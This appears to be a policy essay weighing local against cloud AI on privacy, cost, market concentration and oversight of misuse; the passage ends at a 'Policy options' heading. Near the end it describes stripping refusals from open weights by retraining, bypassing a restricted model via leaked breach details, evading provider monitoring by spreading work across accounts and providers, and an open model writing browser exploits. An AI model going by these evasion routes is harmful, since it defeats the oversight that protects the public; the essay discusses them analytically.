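The cloud model's price barely matters unless the two models are almost equally accurate. When their accuracy differs by less than 1.5 percentage points, the cloud model isn't worth its extra 3 cents, even for a note that contains nothing private.

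The chance of exposure matters most because plausible values differ by a factor of thousands. It depends heavily on how long the provider keeps the note. If a provider has a 1% chance each year of leaking everything it stores, a note it deletes after 30 days has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of leaking, close to the figure in the example, while a note it keeps for five years has about a 1 in 20 chance. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for one of these two periods, depending on the training setting, so switching from five years to 30 days would raise the threshold about sixtyfold. A zero-retention contract or a sealed server would raise it further.

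The value of a right answer depends on who would catch a mistake. The therapist can correct a bad summary in a minute, which costs 67 cents at $40 an hour. Valuing a right answer at 67 cents instead of $2 lowers the threshold to about $70. For a drug dose, where an unnoticed mistake could hurt someone, the same accuracy gap is worth far more, so the threshold is much higher.

The extra chance of exposure from using a cloud model is the cloud's risk minus the laptop's, so it is negative when the laptop is riskier. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach on 4 July 2026. A cloud model might be both safer and more accurate for the owner of one of these servers.

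### Why people don't choose this way

Hardly anyone could fill in the formula, because users have almost no way to estimate its most important figure, the chance of exposure.

Many people never choose, because the chatbot on their phone already runs in the cloud and its privacy settings have defaults. When a company changes those defaults, it changes how it uses the data of people who leave them alone. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had turned that setting on. The new terms allow training unless users turn it off, as Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). The pop-up was better than a silent change, but someone who clicked through without reading could easily have agreed to let Anthropic train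 on their chats.

Opting out of training can also be difficult to do or understand. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study, reports that ChatGPT's main setting at the time turned off training and chat history together. Users who wanted to keep their history had to find a form in a help article, and none of the participants found it. OpenAI has since separated the two settings, but its *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that opting out covers only new conversations.

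There is little published data on how many people opt out of having their data used for training. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites an earlier study in which few people used chatbots' privacy controls and many misunderstood what opting out or deleting data would do.

The harm may also fall on someone other than the person choosing. If a session note leaks, the patient might lose a job, while the therapist might lose a patient. Suppose the leak would cost the patient $10,000 and the therapist $100. A therapist who counts only their own loss, which is below the $270 threshold, uses the cloud, although the patient would have wanted the laptop. Ordinary users also put others at risk when they paste in a friend's message or a colleague's email. Participants in the 2023 interviews worried about entering other people's data but did it anyway.

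Professional rules partly correct this by holding therapists and lawyers responsible for their clients' data. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reply to a friend's message about a miscarriage usually has no such duty to the friend.

### What users say and what they do

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trains on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

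Zou found that people who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more privacy tools, out of five, than similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information, not because they don't care. But someone at the top of the concern scale would use 0.67 more tools than someone at the bottom, about twice the difference between people who knew the policy and those who didn't. People who care about privacy are also more likely to look the policy up, so some of the apparent effect of knowing it may come from concern. All the factors together explained only 18% of the variation in tool use.

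A survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that sells itself on privacy, found that 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that AI companies train on chats. Only 25% knew that the government can subpoena those chats, PPC Land reports. After learning about training, 58% were uncomfortable with it, according to DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026). 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data.

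People nevertheless tell chatbots a great deal. A third of users in DuckDuckGo's survey had told a chatbot something they keep from other people. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. According to The Next Web (2026), the same research found that 20% used them for medical advice.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million messages and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share comes to roughly 50 million a day. The true share could be higher, because the sample leaves out everyone who opted out of training, and those people may discuss private matters more often.

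*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites earlier research which found that users share details of their health and habits but leave out names and other direct identifiers, which protects them only partly.

In another survey, of 300 people, most said they wouldn't give a chatbot access to their personal data in return for more personal answers (*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2025). This is consistent with how much people disclose in conversation, because someone who describes a symptom chooses what to say and gets an answer at once, while someone who connects their email gives access to everything in it for a vaguer benefit. Many users of cloud agents have now given that broader access.

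### What people would pay for privacy

Zou also tried to estimate how much privacy is worth to people in dollars. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, which differed at random in price, human review of chats, training on chats, and sponsored answers. Zou compared each feature's effect on these choices with the effect of adding a dollar to the monthly price. By this estimate, avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46 and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, avoiding human review was worth $15.24.

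People therefore care much more about a person reading their chats than about a model learning from them, although public debate has concentrated on training. A local model avoids all three, which is worth about $21 a month on these figures. The $4,000 machine in the cost example comes to $121 a month, so few people would buy one for privacy alone. Someone whose laptop can already run a good model gets the same benefit with little more effort than setting it up.

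These amounts are probably too high, because nobody had to pay them. Most of the same people (82%) had never paid for more privacy.

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, ran an experiment with 610 participants and small amounts of real money. Participants could earn more by letting an AI assistant use their personal data to pick products, but the data might then leak to a pricing program that would offer them a worse deal. A comparison group risked losing the same amount to a random surcharge, so any difference between the groups came from the leak rather than the risk of losing money.

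When Erlei and colleagues told participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same as in the comparison group. When participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, a possible leak deterred significantly more of them than a possible surcharge did. Participants also bid more than the expected benefit for a label that would reveal whether a future system was safe.

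A chatbot user never knows the exact chance of a leak, so this result suggests that people should avoid cloud AI more than the threshold implies, but most don't. One likely reason is that the experiment described the leak just before people chose, while a chatbot shows an empty text box with no reminder of the risk.

### Why few worried people run models locally

Running a model locally takes technical skill that many consumers lack (S&P Global, 2026). In a survey by the research firm Circana, reported by Tom's Hardware, 35% of respondents weren't interested in having AI on their devices. Of that group, 59%, or about a fifth of everyone asked, thought it would affect their privacy. Some of them may not know that a model running on the device can keep their data from leaving it.

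*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied people on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA who run their own models. They wanted control, privacy and fewer restrictions. One member used a model in therapy and needed it to run locally to protect patients. Another didn't want to send data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data." But members complained that open models were awkward to install, and one calculated that a new Apple computer would take six years to pay for itself. These members are enthusiasts, so ordinary users would probably find the same obstacles harder to overcome.

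### How much AI organisations run themselves

Organisations have lawyers and technicians, so they are better placed to weigh the options, and they still put most of their AI spending in the cloud. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) reports that the world spent $82 billion on servers and storage for AI in the second quarter of 2025, 84.1% of it in cloud and shared data centres. The other 15.9%, about $13 billion, is the usual figure for on-premises AI. *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the cloud's share passed 86% in the next quarter, which left at most about $12 billion for everything else.

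The 15.9% measures spending on hardware and is a poor guide to how often people use it. The $82 billion total includes the huge clusters on which companies train frontier models, which inflates the cloud's share. It leaves out laptops and phones, and a hospital's single server adds almost nothing to it.

Computing in general is more evenly divided. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveyed more than 1,600 participants in spring 2026. Dubie (2026) reports that, on average, their organisations ran 46% of their IT work in outside facilities and 44% in their own data centres. It was the first year that outside facilities had the larger share.

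Companies that sell software and storage for private data centres describe a rush away from the public cloud. In a survey for the software company Cloudera, 66% of respondents said their organisations had moved AI work from the public cloud to their own servers or a private cloud within a year (Virtualization Review, 2026). The 1,500 respondents were IT architects and managers in nine markets (Campus Technology, *Survey*, 2026). Cloudian (2026), which sells storage, found that 79% of 203 IT decision-makers had moved some AI work.

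Those percentages include companies that have moved only one program out of fifty. A private cloud serves a single organisation, but another company may run it, so moving work there doesn't always bring it onto the organisation's own premises. Broadcom (2026) surveyed 1,800 senior IT leaders and asked a better question, about where their organisations mainly run inference for finished products. The share answering "public cloud" fell from 56% to 41% in a year. Broadcom sells private-cloud software, so the result needs support from a source with less at stake.

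Spending on the public cloud is still rising fast. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that spending on rented AI infrastructure will grow 96% in 2026, with $23.3 billion going to inference. Total use is growing so quickly that companies can move some work back in-house and still rent more than before.

Respondents to Broadcom's survey most often named data protection (37%) and security and control (36%) as new demands that AI had placed on them, according to DataCentreNews UK. Cost had replaced security as their main complaint about the public cloud. The motives of cost and security are hard to separate, as they were for the managers in King's survey.

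### Hospitals, law firms, banks and armies

Health care has some of the clearest examples of local AI. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes using small open-weight models to extract 19 kinds of information from dentists' notes without sending the notes anywhere. After extra training on 200 notes, a model with 14 billion weights scored 0.864 out of 1 on 1,000 new notes. The score combines how much of the information the model found with how much of what it reported was right. Public rankings poorly predicted which model would do best, so a clinic choosing a local model should test several on its own records.

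Chuang and colleagues write that such notes can't leave the institution, but acknowledge that cloud processing is possible with institutional review and suitable contracts. Many hospitals therefore keep notes in the building by choice, or because it is the easiest way to comply with the law.

A hospital can use one local model for several jobs. Zhang and colleagues describe one that directs arriving patients to the right department, asks them questions before the appointment, helps the doctor analyse the case and writes the record. They describe a similar arrangement for a government service centre, where the model checks citizens' documents and translates for clerks.

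*HARISSA* cites a 2024 opinion from the American Bar Association's ethics committee that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidences into an AI tool that learns from its input. A firm could avoid this problem by using a local model or a cloud service that doesn't train on its data.

Banks use both local and cloud AI. *HARISSA* notes that some financial companies train and run models in-house on their own data. Others have enough bargaining power to change a provider's terms, as the large banks did with Anthropic. A bank that can get such terms has less reason to give up a frontier model.

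Armed forces have good reason to avoid commercial clouds. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot did well at tasks such as summarising a handbook and a mission report. They concluded that commercial cloud services could support many military uses, but that access and operational security remained a severe concern. Exposing a mission plan could get people killed, so almost no gain in accuracy would justify even a small extra risk of exposure.

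### What the law requires about location

The main rules on sensitive data mostly govern who may handle it and on what terms, but many organisations assume the law requires them to keep it on site.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | A contract with any company that stores or processes patient records | Where the servers are |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An agreement with any company that processes personal data for an organisation, and legal safeguards before the data leaves the EU | Whether the organisation uses its own servers or a provider's |
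| The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion | Informed consent before client confidences go into a tool that learns from them | Cloud tools that don't learn from what lawyers enter |
| The CLOUD Act | US companies must hand over data they control when US authorities make a valid demand, even if it is stored abroad | Data that no US company controls |

European law restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU but allows them under certain conditions, such as when the European Commission has judged the receiving country's protections adequate. A clinic in Lyon can use a cloud model in Frankfurt with the right agreement, since both cities are in the EU. If an American company runs the Frankfurt servers, the US CLOUD Act still applies and can require the company to hand over data stored abroad. The Act does not apply to a server that the clinic owns and runs.

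An organisation that runs a model locally does not need a contract with an AI provider, but it still has other data protection duties. The clinic in Lyon must still keep its records secure, have a lawful reason to use them and let patients see what it holds about them.

Paperwork alone can decide whether an organisation uses local or cloud AI. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a system for conducting research interviews, which its developers built to work with local models. They explain that sending interviews to a commercial provider would require a processing agreement and assurances of compliance that are hard to get from large companies. Providers do offer standard agreements to business customers, but these are hard to check.

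### Reasons other than privacy

Some people would run models locally even if the cloud were perfectly private, because a local model works on a ship, in a rural clinic with a poor connection or during a provider's outage.

A local model can also respond faster, since nothing has to cross a network. *A Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption* (Trusov, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Nvidia model that lets video game characters hold conversations and uses about 2 GB of memory on the player's own machine.

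Local models are often slower on hard questions, because small models need more reasoning to answer them correctly. In *HARISSA*, a model with 4 billion weights answered 78.8% of medical exam questions correctly when it replied directly, taking about 10 seconds per question. Letting it reason first raised this to 86.2% but took 81 seconds, even on a data-centre chip. The paper's method lets the model reason only when its first answer looks wrong, which gave 85.7% in 33 seconds.

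Waiting longer can therefore narrow the accuracy gap in the threshold. If a right answer is worth $2, the 7.4 percentage points of accuracy gained by having the model always reason are worth about 15 cents and take 71 more seconds. That is $7.50 per hour of waiting, which is too little for a therapist who sits and watches but worthwhile for summaries that run overnight.

Owning a copy of the weights lets people change the model. Trusov and colleagues say that a model trained further on as few as 1,000 good examples can outperform an unmodified chatbot on a particular task. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA want to remove restrictions instead. They call the safety filters on closed models "paternalistic" and prefer to set their own limits.

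Anyone who has to get the same result next year needs a model that stays the same. The interviewing system's developers gave this as one reason for supporting local models. A researcher who interviews 200 people in March and 200 in September needs to use the same model for both groups.

After an unannounced change, the therapist has to check the summaries again. If this takes 10 hours a year at $40 an hour, it adds about 21 cents to the cost of each of the 1,920 notes. That removes most of the cloud's 27-cent advantage and lowers the threshold from $270 to about $60. An open-weight model on a rented server would also avoid this cost.

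## Effects on the concentration of AI and on oversight of its use

A therapist who runs an open-weight model on a laptop can ignore a provider's price rises and keep using a version the provider would have retired. If enough people did the same, the few companies that lead AI would have less power over everyone else, but they would also be less able to stop people from using AI to do harm.

### Who leads each layer

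Answering a query in the cloud takes chips, memory, a data centre, a trained model and a service that delivers the answer. A company can dominate one of these layers and have little influence over the others. Local AI makes two more layers important: the publication of model weights, and the operating systems and app stores whose owners decide what a device may run.

The chip and data centre shares in the table below are estimates by Epoch AI. The memory shares come from *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on figures from the research firm TrendForce. The service shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending on AI, and *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives that report's breakdown of spending on open models.

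| Layer | Who leads | If more people run models locally |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, with over 60% of the world's AI computing power | Some work moves to chips in phones, laptops and gaming cards |
| Memory | Samsung (37.8%), SK Hynix (28.7%) and Micron (20.6%) | Little changes, since devices need memory too |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with 71% of AI computing power | They lose some inference but keep the training |
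| Training of frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Little changes directly |
| Published weights | Chinese laboratories, with 89% of US business spending on open models | Users depend on this layer much more |
| Operating systems and app stores | Apple and Google on phones, Microsoft on PCs | Users depend on this layer more |
| Service to users | Anthropic (55%), OpenAI (31%) and Google (9%) of business spending on direct access to models | The leaders lose customers |

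Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, but Anthropic also ranks first in other data. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that Anthropic received 70.1% of spending on closed models on the software platform Databricks in early November.

Epoch AI estimates that the five data-centre companies owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google has about a quarter. Chinese companies have about 5%, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Anthropic rents mostly from Google and Amazon. A business that switches from Google's models to Claude is therefore probably still paying Google indirectly.

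Newcomers would struggle to match what the leaders are spending. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. In July, Google raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026). Private investors are also backing the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

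Local AI is unlikely to end demand for data centres. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its cheap R1 model in January 2025, investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Cheaper tokens instead led people to use far more of them. Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

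### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Suppose four cloud providers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all AI use. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If each provider then loses a quarter of its use to people's own machines, the providers' shares fall to 30%, 22.5%, 15% and 7.5%. The other 25% is divided among millions of owners, whose individual shares are so small that their squares add almost nothing, so the index falls to about 1,690.

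| Layer | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Service, before the move | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Service, after the move | 30, 22.5, 15, 7.5 and millions of tiny shares | about 1,690 |
| Training, if five new laboratories supply the local weights equally | 30, 22.5, 15, 7.5 and five shares of 5 | about 1,810 |
| Training, if one new laboratory supplies them all | 30, 25, 22.5, 15, 7.5 | about 2,310 |
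| Training, if the largest provider supplies them all | 55, 22.5, 15, 7.5 | about 3,810 |

The same change in where people run models can therefore make training either more concentrated or less, depending on how many laboratories publish weights that people want and whether the leading provider is one of them.

The market for business access to models has become more concentrated. By Menlo Ventures' figures, the three largest providers had shares of 40%, 27% and 21% in 2025, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770. The 2026 shares give about 4,070. Over the same year, open-weight models improved quickly and businesses used them more.

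### Share of use and share of spending

Open-weight models account for a large and growing share of the tokens businesses use but a tiny share of what they spend. Several companies that route customers' requests to many models publish their own counts. Vercel, which hosts web applications, reports its figures in the *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Taboga uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account.

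| Where | Open-weight share of tokens | Earlier share | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures' figures for US businesses, September 2026 | 19% | 11% a year before | 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | 11% in April | Under 4% |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | 7.3% in July | Not published |
| OpenRouter, July 2026 | Up to 77% | Up to 38% in January | Not published |

The OpenRouter figures are upper limits, because Taboga counts only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and groups everything else together. OpenRouter is also the least typical of the four, since it attracts developers who want to switch between models. In July 2026 its five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The four American companies still processed nearly forty times as many tokens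 on OpenRouter as in January 2025.

Price explains most of the difference between open models' share of use and their share of spending. 岳 reports that open models cost American businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. If open models handle 19% of the tokens at those prices, they account for about 4% of spending, which matches what Menlo Ventures found. Share of use better indicates how much customers depend on the closed companies, while share of spending shows who can afford to train the next model.

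A minority of companies are switching to open models, though a few heavy users can account for many tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of American businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp paid for a platform serving open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

These counts exclude models running on laptops. Downloads are the nearest substitute, though they don't show whether anyone used the model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models account for 41.4% of downloads of generative models, about five percentage points more than American ones, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Chinese models lead by much less in downloads than in spending.

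### Why businesses pay more for closed models

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to measure how much money customers lose by ignoring open models. In their 2025 OpenRouter data, closed models handled 80% of the tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open models. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' benchmark scores and usually caught up within months.

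For each week of that summer, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than some open model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was one. A Qwen model with 235 billion weights cost less and scored higher, but far fewer people used it. They calculated that if every customer of such a closed model had switched to the open one, average prices would have fallen by 71% and benchmark scores would have risen by 14%. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion, that would save $24.8 billion a year.

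That estimate is probably much too high. Nagle and Yue assume that switching is free, that benchmarks measure everything customers care about, and that OpenRouter, which handles under 1% of the market, is typical of the rest. They also acknowledge that customers could have saved part of the $24.8 billion by moving to a newer closed model. That part is the cost of being slow to update, a problem that open models don't solve.

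Nagle and Yue list several reasons for staying with closed models. Companies have tuned their instructions to one model, and they want a supplier they can sue. Some managers choose a well-known provider because nobody will blame them for it, as buyers once did with IBM. Nagle and Yue also met people who mistakenly believed that foreign agents could intercept questions to a foreign-trained model even if it ran on the company's own servers.

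Taboga gives more importance to what comes with the model. A business usually buys a working system that includes tools, search, fast servers, support and a contract, none of which come with a file of weights. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, had to stop taking new subscribers soon after releasing the model in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

Closed models from the four leading American companies fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July, so customers there were less attached to them than the earlier data suggested. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, offers a likely explanation, which is that closed models do the valuable work and open ones do cheap work in bulk. Agents now produce 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Menlo Ventures, and they create a lot of bulk work. Customers seem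 to have added cheap models for this work and kept paying for expensive ones elsewhere.

### Limits on prices and lock-in

Open weights can hold down prices even if few people run them. Any company with suitable servers can host a published model, so no host can charge much more than the cost of running it. A closed provider whose model is only slightly better has to keep its price close to what the hosts charge. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, writes that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price."

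Nagle and Yue's own data seem to contradict this. They calculated how much more users of open models would pay if those models disappeared and they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The increase was only 1% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, because closed companies also sell cheap small models. But the calculation assumes that these companies would keep their prices the same, and they might charge more for small models without open rivals. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to reach a given benchmark score, suggests, without proving, that competition caused a large fall in prices.

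Competition from open models only weakly limits the prices of the best models, because customers who need the highest accuracy still have to pay what the leading companies charge. *The Price of Progress* found that open models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, while closed models had the lowest error rates. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and Kimi K3 cost $15.

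Published weights reduce lock-in. A clinic that has tested its summaries on an open-weight model can keep the model when it changes hosts, or run it in-house if every host raises its price. Customers can also leave closed models when the savings are large enough. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But much of the lock-in comes from chat history, connected accounts and the memory of agents that run on a vendor's machines, and having the weights doesn't remove it.

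A sizeable industry already hosts other companies' open models. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, predicts that the frontier companies will become an oligopoly like today's cloud providers, and that open models will make more money in total but spread it over many more companies.

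### Who pays for published weights

Users of local AI depend on a few laboratories, which could stop publishing their models. Kimi receives 61% of American businesses' spending on open models, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Qwen 3%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,130, so the market for open models is about as concentrated as the market for closed ones. Spending is a poorer guide to what people run on laptops, because Kimi K3 is far too large for one and people who run a small Qwen model at home pay nothing for it.

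Publishing a model's weights is hard to justify by its short-term financial return. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimated the costs and benefits of openness from developers' choices on Hugging Face. The short-term benefits covered less than half the cost, so developers must be expecting later benefits, such as more companies building on their models. Those expectations can change with a new chief executive or a year of poor results.

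The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 suggests which publishers are most at risk. Shares in Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM, fell 35.1% within two days and those of MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, fell 17.1%, while Alibaba lost only 0.7%. Taboga warns that other news affected the market that week, but the pattern makes sense. A company that sells little except access to its models suffers when a rival gives away a better one, whereas Alibaba also earns money from its cloud and its shops.

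If so, the publishers most likely to last are those with something else to sell. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that run them. In October 2026, days after releasing a closed model, Muse Wonder, Meta published Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights, and Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model. Taboga argues more generally that a company that controls a bottleneck gains when the products used with it become cheap. Free models can therefore make training more competitive while leaving customers more dependent on whoever sells the chips, the cloud or the device.

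Some open models may also depend on closed ones. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering everything independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that if the claims are right, the open laboratories are largely relying on work that the closed ones paid for.

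Distillation, in which one model is trained to copy another, may work less well for long tasks. Taboga explains that the copy learns what to do in situations the original meets, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If the copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has a 39% chance of making at least one in 50 steps and an 87% chance in 200. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that the most valuable training material is now the simulated tasks in which agents practise, and that closed companies can hide these more easily than their models' answers. Chinese laboratories also complain of a shortage of chips.

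These are reasons to expect the lag between open and closed models to grow, but in the spring it was still only about four months. If every laboratory stopped publishing open models, the therapist's summaries would be just as good a year later. Users who need current knowledge or have to keep up with competitors would lose much more.

Reliance on Chinese laboratories worries many Western governments and companies. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence, which is a good reason not to send patient notes to a service run from China. The law matters much less when the model runs on a laptop, because the laboratory never receives the notes. But a local copy keeps any slant or censorship its developers trained into it.

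### Device makers as gatekeepers

Local AI may also move power to the companies that make devices. The consultancy Frontier Economics argues in *AI beyond the cloud* that control is shifting from the cloud to operating systems, chip supply and digital platforms, and that regulators who look only at the cloud could miss the shift.

Apple's and Google's assistants come with the phone and can use features and data that other apps can't reach or can reach only with permission. Apple also chooses which requests stay on the device, and it doesn't let agents such as nanoMuse operate other apps. So a rival could offer a better local model and still do less for its users.

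Personal computers are more open. Anyone can install Ollama on a Windows or Mac laptop and choose among thousands of models without permission from Microsoft or Apple. But Microsoft's dominance of PC software in the 1990s shows that a company can have power over machines other people own. Most people also carry a phone rather than a powerful laptop.

Convenience could concentrate local AI even without restrictions. Stanley quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging service Signal, as saying that "people don't want to run their own servers." Anyone can run an email server, yet most people use Gmail or one of a few similar services. Stanley thinks the ability to leave still matters. This seems right, because a company has to treat customers better if some of them can leave.

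In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that these companies could restrict access to chips and data, or use their position in markets such as phones to steer customers' choices. In July 2024 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote that open-weight models could encourage innovation and give consumers more choice. In October 2025 the UK authority gave Apple and Google a special status in mobile platforms that lets it set rules for their conduct.

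### What a provider can do about misuse

Every request to a closed model passes through its provider's systems, so the provider can look for misuse across many conversations, refuse requests and close accounts. It can also correct a fault for all its customers in one update, or withdraw the model. A laboratory that has published a model's weights can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but the owner of a copy can remove the refusals with further training.

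Anthropic used this control in April 2026. It said that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have used the model as soon as defenders did.

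Outsiders got around the restrictions on a Mythos model by using details from the break-in at the contractor Mercor. Keeping a model closed also delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, so the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was about as good at hacking as closed models had been around the time Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

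Epoch AI has shown that GLM-5.3, an open model, wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. The model worked from security fixes, which Firefox's developers publish in the browser's public code before the updated browser reaches users. A closed provider could have refused such requests or noticed a customer making them repeatedly, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy. Firefox's developers can also run the same model to see how quickly an attacker would succeed, and they can shorten the delay before users get each fix.

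A half-year delay is useful because it can be long enough to repair the most important software. It is less useful against misuse that can't be countered quickly, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon, because defences may still not be ready when the capability becomes available.

Large open-weight models are still subject to some oversight. The strongest ones need a server that few people own, so many people who use them for harm would have to rent one. The cloud company can close an account after a complaint, though it normally doesn't read what its customers' models produce. If someone runs a small model on their own laptop, no cloud company can cut off their access.

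If a quarter of all AI use moved from the cloud to local models, cloud providers would probably lose sight of more than a quarter of misuse, because someone planning a crime has more reason to move than someone translating a menu. Therapists working with patient notes also have a strong reason to move, and an outside observer could not tell the two groups apart.

Sealed cloud services create part of the same problem. If the provider can't read users' conversations, it can't look for misuse across them. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, run automatic checks inside the protected area, and update or withdraw the model, so it keeps more control than if it had published the weights.

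### Monitoring as surveillance

A provider's software has to examine every conversation to find the few dangerous ones. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models exists for this purpose, and by default it also covers harmless private conversations, such as one about a divorce. Once the records exist, a court can demand them, as in the New York Times case, and a government can ask for more records.

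The objection is also about who decides. A company that can refuse requests decides what counts as misuse, and can change that definition under pressure from a government or for commercial reasons. When Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, the others had to wait to find their own weaknesses. Its reasons may have been good, but a small hospital outside the programme had no say. In a market with an index above 4,000, two or three companies make most of these decisions for everyone.

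Monitoring also catches determined people late. Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts it complained of only after about 16 million exchanges. A careful person could use fewer accounts, spread the work over several providers and finish it on an open-weight model. Ordinary users give up the same amount of privacy whether or not monitoring catches such people.

This reply is strong for everyday harms. A local model that writes a fraudulent email adds little to what a criminal can already do, and preventing that would not justify reading a billion people's conversations. The reply is weaker where one success could kill many people, since even unreliable detection might then be very valuable. Few laptops can run the models that could help with such an attack, so a society could monitor the most capable models closely and leave the therapist's alone. But small models keep improving, and the therapist's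 next laptop may run one that could help with such an attack.

Providers can also make oversight less intrusive without giving it up. Anthropic's September arrangement lets large customers keep the logs themselves, which addresses much of the concern about where they are stored, but Anthropic still decides what its scanning software looks for.

### Policy options

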